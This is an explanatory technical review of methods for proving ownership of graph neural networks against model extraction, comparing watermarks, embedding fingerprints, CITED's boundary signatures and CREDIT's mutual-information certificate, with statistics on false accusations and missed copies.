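An ownership test gives a false positive when it classifies an independent model as a copy, and a false negative when it classifies a copy as independent. Agreement on ordinary inputs is weak evidence of copying because two good models of the same task agree anyway. Suppose an independent model agrees with the target on 80% of inputs and a copy agrees on 95%. Ten matches out of ten prove little, since the independent model achieves that 11% of the time. Requiring 42 matches in a row reduces the false-positive rate to about 1 in 12,000, but the test then detects the copy only 12% of the time.

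Using more inputs and allowing some disagreement works better. Over 500 inputs, the honest model should match about 400 times and the surrogate about 475, so a threshold of 440 separates them almost perfectly. But the owner has to know the honest model's 80% match rate in advance. A competitor's more accurate model might match on 88%, and with the same threshold the owner would wrongly accuse that competitor about half the time.

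Secret queries with arbitrary answers largely avoid this problem. If an independent model matches each of $n$ secret answers with probability $p$, the chance of at least $k$ matches is

$$P(K\ge k)=\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}$$

With ten secret queries, and an independent model that in effect guesses, the false-positive rates are:

| Matches required | Ten classes | Two classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
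| 4 of 10 | 1.3% | 83% |
| 6 of 10 | 0.015% | 38% |
| 8 of 10 | 0.00004% | 5.5% |

Six matches would be convincing evidence of copying for a ten-class model but worthless for a two-class toxicity classifier, whose owner needs more secret graphs. With 200 of them, an independent model would match on 60% or more only about 0.3% of the time.

Multiplying the chances of a match on each secret query assumes that the queries are statistically independent. If all ten contain the same trigger and have the same secret answer, an independent model that happens to put the trigger in that class matches all ten at once. The false-positive rate for ten classes is then nearer to one in ten than one in ten billion. The risk of a false accusation also grows with the number of suspects tested. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an owner who checks 1,000 honest models should expect to accuse one of them.

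### Owners who make false claims

The accuser may be dishonest, so Waheed and colleagues assume that every owner registers their model before deploying it, with a secure timestamp and a cryptographic commitment (a short code that reveals any later change to the model). An accusation can succeed only if the accuser's model has the earlier date, so it fails if a thief extracts a model and then accuses its real owner.

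Registering the model alone is not enough if the accuser chooses the test queries. Two unrelated seven-class models agree on roughly a seventh of inputs by chance. A dishonest accuser with an old registered model could run 10,000 inputs through both models, keep 50 of the 1,400 or so on which they agree, and present these as secret queries with a perfect match. To prevent this, owners should have to register their secret queries too. Registration dates also don't protect an honest developer whose model came second. That developer depends entirely on the test having few false positives.

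### Four watermarks

To watermark a model, the owner trains it to give secret answers to special inputs. Researchers have tried several kinds of input:

- RandomWM uses randomly generated graphs with random features and assigns labels to them. Its inventors tested it only on node classifiers.
- BackdoorWM puts a trigger into real inputs and teaches the model to answer with a chosen class. In Zhao and colleagues' node-level version, the trigger sets 20 features of a node to 0.99. The original paper also covered graph classifiers, on NCI1 and two collections of social graphs.
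- ImperceptibleWM makes its trigger graphs hard to distinguish from ordinary ones, so that a thief can't recognise the owner's test and refuse to answer it. Its designers also wanted to make watermarks harder to forge.
- SurviveWM comes from *Making Watermark Survive Model Extraction Attacks in Graph Neural Networks* (2023), by Haiming Wang and colleagues. They designed it for graph classifiers and tested it on ENZYMES and on MSRC-9, a set of pictures converted into graphs.

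SurviveWM adds a soft nearest neighbour loss to the training, which measures how thoroughly two groups of vectors are mixed. The loss is meant to make the network represent secret graphs and ordinary graphs in similar ways, so that anyone who copies its ordinary behaviour also copies the secret answers.

A watermark can make the model less accurate. On seven homophilic node-level graphs, Zhao and colleagues measured median losses of 3.9 points for RandomWM, 3.3 for BackdoorWM, 1.7 for ImperceptibleWM and 0.1 for SurviveWM. The losses can be much larger when the model classifies whole graphs. In *CREDIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained all four watermarks into GCN classifiers for ENZYMES. Accuracy was 42.8% without a watermark, 39.1% with RandomWM, 38.2% with BackdoorWM, 26.9% with ImperceptibleWM and 15.3% with SurviveWM, which is below the 16.7% expected from guessing. SurviveWM's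 inventors designed it for this task, so the cause may be a faulty reimplementation.

### Why copying can erase a watermark

A surrogate learns only from the answers the attacker collects. The first layer of a GCN computes $\hat{A}XW^{(0)}$, where row $j$ of $W^{(0)}$ holds the weights for feature $j$. The gradient for that row is a sum in which each term contains the value of feature $j$ at some node. If the feature is 0 in every query, the gradient is 0 and the training loss never changes those weights.

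Suppose the owner of a toxicity classifier creates a secret test for copies by adding a feature for an atom type that does not exist and training the model to classify any molecule with that feature as harmless. No real molecule has the feature, so an attacker who queries real molecules learns nothing about it, and the surrogate's weights for it stay at their random starting values. The surrogate's result on the secret test therefore depends on chance, even if it agrees with the target on every real molecule.

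*CITED* (Shen, Seraj and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument more generally: attackers prefer natural, informative queries, which rarely activate a trigger unrelated to the task.

A trigger built from common features is more likely to carry over to the surrogate, because ordinary queries contain parts of it. But those features also help predict the true class, so an independently trained model may give the secret answer too. Using more common features therefore reduces false negatives but risks more false positives.

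### Watermark survival

To measure watermark survival, Zhao and colleagues repeated the owner's check on the extracted surrogates. These are their results for the Computers graph at a budget of 0.25:

| Watermark | Verification on target | Verification on surrogate | Surrogate's median fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BackdoorWM | 100% | 59.2% | 71.1% |
| RandomWM | 100% | 14.7% | 85.3% |
| SurviveWM | 100% | 10.0% | 74.6% |
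| ImperceptibleWM | 100% | 0.0% | 84.3% |

RandomWM and ImperceptibleWM have the most faithful surrogates in this table and almost no surviving signal.

SurviveWM's 10.0% is no evidence of copying, because Computers has ten classes and guessing gives the same rate. Its results on other graphs also follow the number of classes closely, as these figures for the MEA0 attack show:

| Dataset | Classes | Expected from guessing | SurviveWM on surrogate |
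| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PubMed | 3 | 33.3% | 33.9% |
| CoauthorPhysics | 5 | 20.0% | 20.5% |
| Photo | 8 | 12.5% | 12.3% |
| CoauthorCS | 15 | 6.7% | 7.2% |
| RomanEmpire | 18 | 5.6% | 5.5% |

On Computers, the survival rate of the BackdoorWM watermark ranged from 5% after the Realistic attack to 70% after one of the MEA attacks. The rate also varied by graph, and after MEA0 it was 70.8% on AmazonRatings and 5.8% on RomanEmpire. Giving the attacker more queries or more detailed answers did not reliably transfer the watermark to the copy. Zhao and colleagues tried nine combinations of query budget and output on RomanEmpire, and the survival rate never exceeded 5.9%.

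Some of these percentages are based on very few trigger nodes. On CiteSeer and PubMed, BackdoorWM's average over three runs is always 0, 33.3, 66.7 or 100%, which is what a single trigger node per run would produce. If so, the target model scores 100% in a run by giving one correct answer, which an independent model could also do about a third of the time on a three-class dataset like PubMed. The Photo results fit eight trigger nodes, which is better but still few.

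In most runs, ImperceptibleWM survives either completely or not at all. It never survived on the Computers dataset, but on PubMed it survived all three runs for five of the twelve attacks. An owner could hardly rely on it without knowing in advance which pattern their model would follow.

### The watermarks under their original conditions

Zhao and colleagues' main test used node classifiers, which is unfair to SurviveWM, so they repeated it with graph classifiers and the original settings, using ten random seeds and all twelve attacks.

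| Dataset | Target | Surrogate, median | Expected from guessing | Surrogates rated effective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSRC-9 | 88.2% | 5.9% | 12.5% | 42% |
| ENZYMES | 57.3% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 51% |
| PROTEINS | 83.1% | 65.2% | 50.0% | 67% |

The last column uses SurviveWM's own criterion, under which the watermark is effective if the suspect matches more secret answers than both an unmarked model and a random one. This criterion is easy to meet, since an innocent suspect would pass a third of the time if all three models were equally likely to score highest and there were no ties. The original paper reported a rate above 90%, but according to Zhao and colleagues it measured this on the protected model instead of on a surrogate.

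The attacks that use no real data are an exception. On MSRC-9, their surrogates matched 41 to 47% of the secret answers, and the watermark was effective for every seed, while surrogates from MEA0 matched none. The percentages fit a set of 17 secret graphs, so 47% is 8 matches. An independent model that guesses would get 8 or more only about once in 2,000 tries. Zhao and colleagues suggest that SurviveWM's training places the secret graphs in a region that strange synthetic queries also reach. Zhu and colleagues' attacks use edited real graphs, which fall between real graphs and strange synthetic ones, and it is unclear whether these queries would transfer the watermark to the surrogate.

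The original test of BackdoorWM trained a second GCN on the first one's softened probabilities. Under those conditions, Zhao and colleagues found median survival of 100% on PubMed, 70% on Computers, 37.5% on Photo, and 0% on CiteSeer and RomanEmpire. On Computers, two of the five marked targets gave every node the same class. Any copy of such a model passes the test, but so would any other model that always gave that class. Excluding those two runs leaves results of 80%, 70% and 30%, so the median is still 70%.

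For comparison, Zhao and colleagues found that an untrained GCN gives the secret answers 2% of the time on Computers. This baseline is too lenient, because a real responder will have trained their model. The repeat also covered only node classifiers, so it doesn't show how well BackdoorWM survives the extraction of a graph classifier.

### Fingerprints from embeddings

A fingerprint uses behaviour that the model already has, so the owner doesn't need to change the training or sacrifice accuracy. GrOVe, which Waheed and colleagues present as the first fingerprint for graph neural networks, uses the model's embeddings, the vectors that represent nodes. Two networks trained from different random starting points usually represent the same node by different vectors. If a surrogate was trained to reproduce the target's vectors, its own should be unusually close to them.

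The verifier needs the suspect model's embeddings for a set of test nodes and must decide whether they look more like the target's or an independent model's. GrOVe relies on several additional models to learn the difference, which makes it slow on large graphs. GNNFingers, a fingerprinting framework from 2024, has a similar drawback. According to Shen, Seraj and colleagues, this approach often requires the owner to train both copies and independent models as references.

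Waheed and colleagues tested GrOVe on six datasets and three backbones and reported error rates close to zero, even when an independent model had the same training data and architecture as the target. GrOVe did less well in a later test by Zhao and colleagues on extracted node classifiers, where it detected 74% of the copies and wrongly flagged 0.4% of the independent models.

The choice of attack may explain part of the difference. Waheed and colleagues used the 2021 attack by Shen, He and colleagues, which trains the surrogate on the target's embeddings. Most of the benchmark's attacks train it on classes or probabilities, which do not determine the embeddings. Zhu and colleagues' attacker receives only class names, so there is no reason to expect the surrogate's embeddings to resemble the target's. GrOVe is therefore best suited to services that return embeddings.

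A suspect can also disguise embeddings without changing any prediction. If a copy represents a node as (1, 0), its owner can swap the two numbers in every vector and swap the matching weights in the final layer. The node becomes (0, 1) and keeps its class. Waheed and colleagues report that GrOVe withstands known ways of removing a fingerprint, but a verifier should still check for simple reorderings and rotations of the embeddings.

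Zhao and colleagues also tested Integrity, a fingerprint based on a model's answers to selected queries. On the Computers dataset, surrogates matched 48.0% of the fingerprint on average, and their median agreement with the target on ordinary nodes was 49.1%. On the Photo dataset, the figures were 51.0% and 75.7%. The fingerprint was therefore no better than ordinary agreement at revealing a copy. An owner also couldn't tell whether a 48% match is suspicious without knowing how much of the fingerprint independent models match.

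### CITED's boundary signature

CITED, which Shen, Seraj and colleagues published in February 2026, looks for inputs where competent models are likely to disagree. Two good classifiers will both recognise a typical physics paper, so their agreement on it is not evidence of copying. On a paper halfway between physics and biology, the answer depends on where each model puts its boundary, and a surrogate may have learned the target's boundary from the queries.

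CITED works on node classifiers and doesn't alter the target. It first looks for nodes near the boundary. If $Z_{v,p}$ and $Z_{v,q}$ are the highest and second-highest raw class scores of node $v$, and $H(v)$ is the entropy of its class probabilities, the boundary score is

$$s(v)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(Z_{v,q}-Z_{v,p}\big)-\lambda H(v)$$

The owner takes the nodes with the lowest scores. As printed, the first term is always zero, because it applies ReLU to the second-highest class score minus the highest, which is never positive. The formula then selects by entropy alone, which favours nodes whose predicted probability is spread across many classes rather than split between two. The paper probably has the subtraction reversed, since Shen, Seraj and colleagues describe the term as measuring the gap between the top two classes.

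The owner then adds more nodes that resemble the boundary nodes, using three measures:

- Margin is the distance between a node's embedding and that of the nearest boundary node with the same predicted class.
- Thickness compares the two nodes' class probabilities and takes into account how much more confident the model is about one than the other.
- Heterogeneity is the share of the node's neighbours to which the model gives a different class.

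The score is margin plus weighted thickness minus weighted heterogeneity, after rescaling. The nodes with the lowest scores join the boundary nodes, and together with the target's answers they form the signature. On some graphs, thickness alone works nearly as well as the full combination. On Cora with class labels, it reached 53.6 on the paper's main verification measure, compared with 54.9 for the full combination.

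If a suspect model returns classes, the owner calculates the share of signature nodes on which it agrees with the target model. If it returns embeddings, the owner computes the Wasserstein distance between its embeddings and the target's, which measures how far one set of points would have to move to match the other. Both tests need a threshold that separates copies from independent models.

### What CITED assumes and proves

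Shen, Seraj and colleagues assume that independently trained models have distinct decision boundaries, even with the same data and architecture. They also assume that attackers prefer to query near the boundary, while ordinary customers mostly ask about clear cases, and that an attacker needs some minimum number of answers to build a useful copy.

The assumption about attackers' queries fits MSA-AU but not Podhajski and colleagues' attack, which queries typical nodes. A copy can also match the original poorly near the decision boundary, as Song and colleagues' did on Cora, so a signature made of nodes near the boundary could fail to identify a copy that matches well elsewhere.

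For class labels, CITED's theorem treats the surrogate as the target with small random changes to its weights. If $C$ is the number of classes, $\gamma$ the gap between a node's two highest raw scores and $\sigma$ the scale of the resulting changes in the output, the theorem states that the two models agree on the node with probability

$$P(\text{same class})\ \ge\ 1-(C-1)\,e^{-\gamma^2/(8\sigma^2)}$$

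With seven classes, the theorem guarantees nothing unless $\gamma$ exceeds about 3.8 times $\sigma$, and a guarantee of 95% agreement requires a $\gamma$ of 6.2 times $\sigma$. But CITED's signature consists mainly of nodes where $\gamma$ is small, which is where the guarantee is weakest.

The theorem also assumes that a surrogate's weights are close to the target's. This is doubtful, because an attacker usually starts from new random weights and may choose a different backbone. The theorem doesn't cover independent models either, so it sets no limit on false positives.

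The theorem for embeddings has a more basic problem. It gives a lower bound on the chance that the distance between the two models' embeddings is less than $\lambda$:

$$P(D<\lambda)\ \ge\ 1-e^{-(\Delta-\lambda)^2/(2\sigma^2)},\qquad 0<\lambda<\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest possible distance. This bound gets stronger as $\lambda$ shrinks. Taken at its word, it implies a positive chance that random changes to the weights leave the embeddings exactly where they were, and for most networks that can't be right. The case for CITED therefore has to come from its experiments.

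### How well CITED separates copies from independent models

For each test, Shen, Seraj and colleagues trained 15 surrogates and 15 independent models, using five backbones and different random seeds. They report AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen surrogate looks more like the target than a randomly chosen independent model does. Guessing gives 50%. These are the results for a target with the GCNII backbone, a deeper version of GCN:

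| Dataset | GrOVe, embeddings | CITED, embeddings | CITED, classes | BackdoorWM, classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 73.0% | 100% | 93.9% | 50.2% |
| CiteSeer | 79.7% | 100% | 99.9% | 59.4% |
| PubMed | 57.6% | 100% | 98.5% | 39.1% |
| Photo | 92.4% | 100% | 75.7% | 50.1% |
| Computers | 88.3% | 100% | 85.3% | 27.6% |
| CoauthorCS | 90.5% | 100% | 85.5% | 34.2% |
| CoauthorPhysics | 98.5% | 100% | 85.5% | 39.0% |

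CITED does much better than the watermarks when ownership is tested with class labels, which is the harder and more useful case. Of the 21 results for RandomWM, BackdoorWM and SurviveWM across the seven datasets, 14 are below 50%, so the independent models often matched the secret answers better than the copies did. This supports the finding that watermarks tend to disappear during extraction, though results as low as 16% suggest that the two groups of models also differ systematically. The perfect scores at the embedding level are weak evidence about attackers who see only classes, because those surrogates learned directly from the target's embeddings.

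The paper's main measure, ARUC, gives lower numbers than AUC because it also depends on the threshold. At each threshold from 0 to 1, it takes the share of surrogates caught or the share of independent models cleared, whichever is smaller, and then averages these values. If every surrogate scored 0.9 and every independent model 0.6, AUC would be 100% but ARUC only 30%, because only thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9 separate the two groups. On CiteSeer with class labels, CITED's ARUC was 59.3 in the main experiment, compared with 15 to 21 for the watermarks.

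Fifteen independent models are too few to show that false accusations would be rare. Even if a test flagged none of the 15, its actual false-positive rate could be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. An accusation of theft would need a comparison with hundreds of independent models, including good ones trained on similar data.

Shen, Seraj and colleagues tested only node classifiers, but much of the method should also work for classifiers of whole graphs. An owner could compute margin and thickness from pooled vectors and leave out heterogeneity, since separate graphs, such as molecules, have no neighbours. MSA-AU would be a natural test because it concentrates its queries near the decision boundary.

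### CREDIT's certificate

CREDIT, which Shen, Cheng and colleagues also published in February 2026, aims to bound the test's error rates mathematically. It measures how much two models' embeddings reveal about each other, using mutual information:

$$I(U;V)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(U,V)}{p(U)\,p(V)}\right]$$

The mutual information between $U$ and $V$ is zero if knowing $U$ tells you nothing about $V$. For two models that each choose between two equally common classes, it is 1 bit if they always agree and about 0.71 bits if they agree on 95% of inputs. In principle, reordering or rotating a copy's embeddings doesn't change mutual information, so neither change should hide the copy from CREDIT.

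The owner applies the method in four steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the embeddings of the deployed model.
2. Keep a verification set of inputs separate from the inputs that attackers query.
3. Run those inputs through the suspect and estimate the mutual information between its embeddings and the target's noisy ones.
4. Declare the suspect a copy if the estimate exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

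The noise limits how much any model can share with the target. If $\Delta$ is the largest distance between the target's embeddings of two neighbouring inputs and $n$ is the number of inputs, the limit is

$$\beta=\frac{\Delta^2 n}{2\sigma^2}$$

provided that the suspect's embeddings don't depend on the noise once the inputs are known. With $\Delta=1$, raising $\sigma$ from 0.27 to 0.45 lowers the limit per input from 6.9 to 2.5. Shen, Cheng and colleagues found values of $\sigma$ between 0.25 and 0.45 acceptable and chose 0.27 as the best compromise between accuracy and verification. In their analysis, more noise means more false accusations but fewer missed copies.

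They set the threshold as a share of the limit:

$$\tau=\beta\left[1-\rho\,\exp\left(-\frac{Q\beta}{\eta\,d\,|\mathcal{V}|}\right)\right]$$

Here $Q$ is the attacker's query budget, $d$ is the length of the embedding, $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the size of the verification set, and $\rho$ and $\eta$ are constants between 0 and 1. The formula assumes that more queries produce a closer copy, so the suspect has to share more information before the test classifies it as a copy. With $\beta=8$, $\rho=\eta=0.5$, $d=64$ and 100 verification inputs, the threshold is about 4.9 for an attack with 100 queries and 7.7 for one with 1,000.

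The owner therefore has to know or guess how many queries the thief made. If the owner guesses 1,000 when the real number was 100, the copy could go undetected. Splitting the attack between accounts would make the number harder to guess accurately.

### What the certificate covers

If a surrogate's true mutual information with the target is $I$ and this exceeds $\tau$, CREDIT bounds the chance of missing it by

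$$P(\text{missed copy})\ \le\ \exp\left(-\frac{2\,|\mathcal{V}|\,(I-\tau)^2}{C^2}\right)$$

where $C$ limits how sensitive the estimate is to individual inputs. With 100 verification inputs and a gap of $0.2C$ between $I$ and $\tau$, the bound is 0.03%. With a gap of $0.05C$ it is 61%, and with no gap it is 100%. The bound on false accusations also shrinks exponentially as the verification set grows.

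These guarantees cover errors in measuring the mutual information. They don't prove that surrogates lie above the threshold and independent models below it, which a reliable verdict also requires. A larger verification set makes the estimate more precise, but if a poor copy's true mutual information is below $\tau$, it also makes the wrong verdict more certain.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues argue that an independent model shares negligible information with the target. This seems unlikely when both models are good at the same task. If they agree on 80% of inputs in a balanced two-class problem, their predictions share about 0.28 bits per input. Their embeddings must share at least as much, because each model computes its prediction from its embedding. The test therefore has to distinguish between different amounts of shared information, and a good independent model will share more with the target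 than a poor one.

CREDIT's best results are for images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs, it perfectly separated copies from independent models with four backbones. Its noise does little harm to the accuracy of most graph classifiers. A GCN's accuracy fell from 42.8% to 40.6% on ENZYMES and rose from 71.0% to 72.5% on PROTEINS.

When Zhao and colleagues tested CREDIT on surrogates of graph classifiers, its AUC was only 0.778 on ENZYMES and 0.750 on PROTEINS. In roughly one comparison out of four, the independent model looked more like a copy than the real copy did. Unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain these scores, because Bolin Shen and Yushun Dong worked on both CREDIT and the benchmark. CREDIT also needs the suspect model's embeddings, which a service that returns only class names does not reveal. The owner would have to persuade a court or a trusted verifier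 to demand them, with matching predictions as the strongest evidence.
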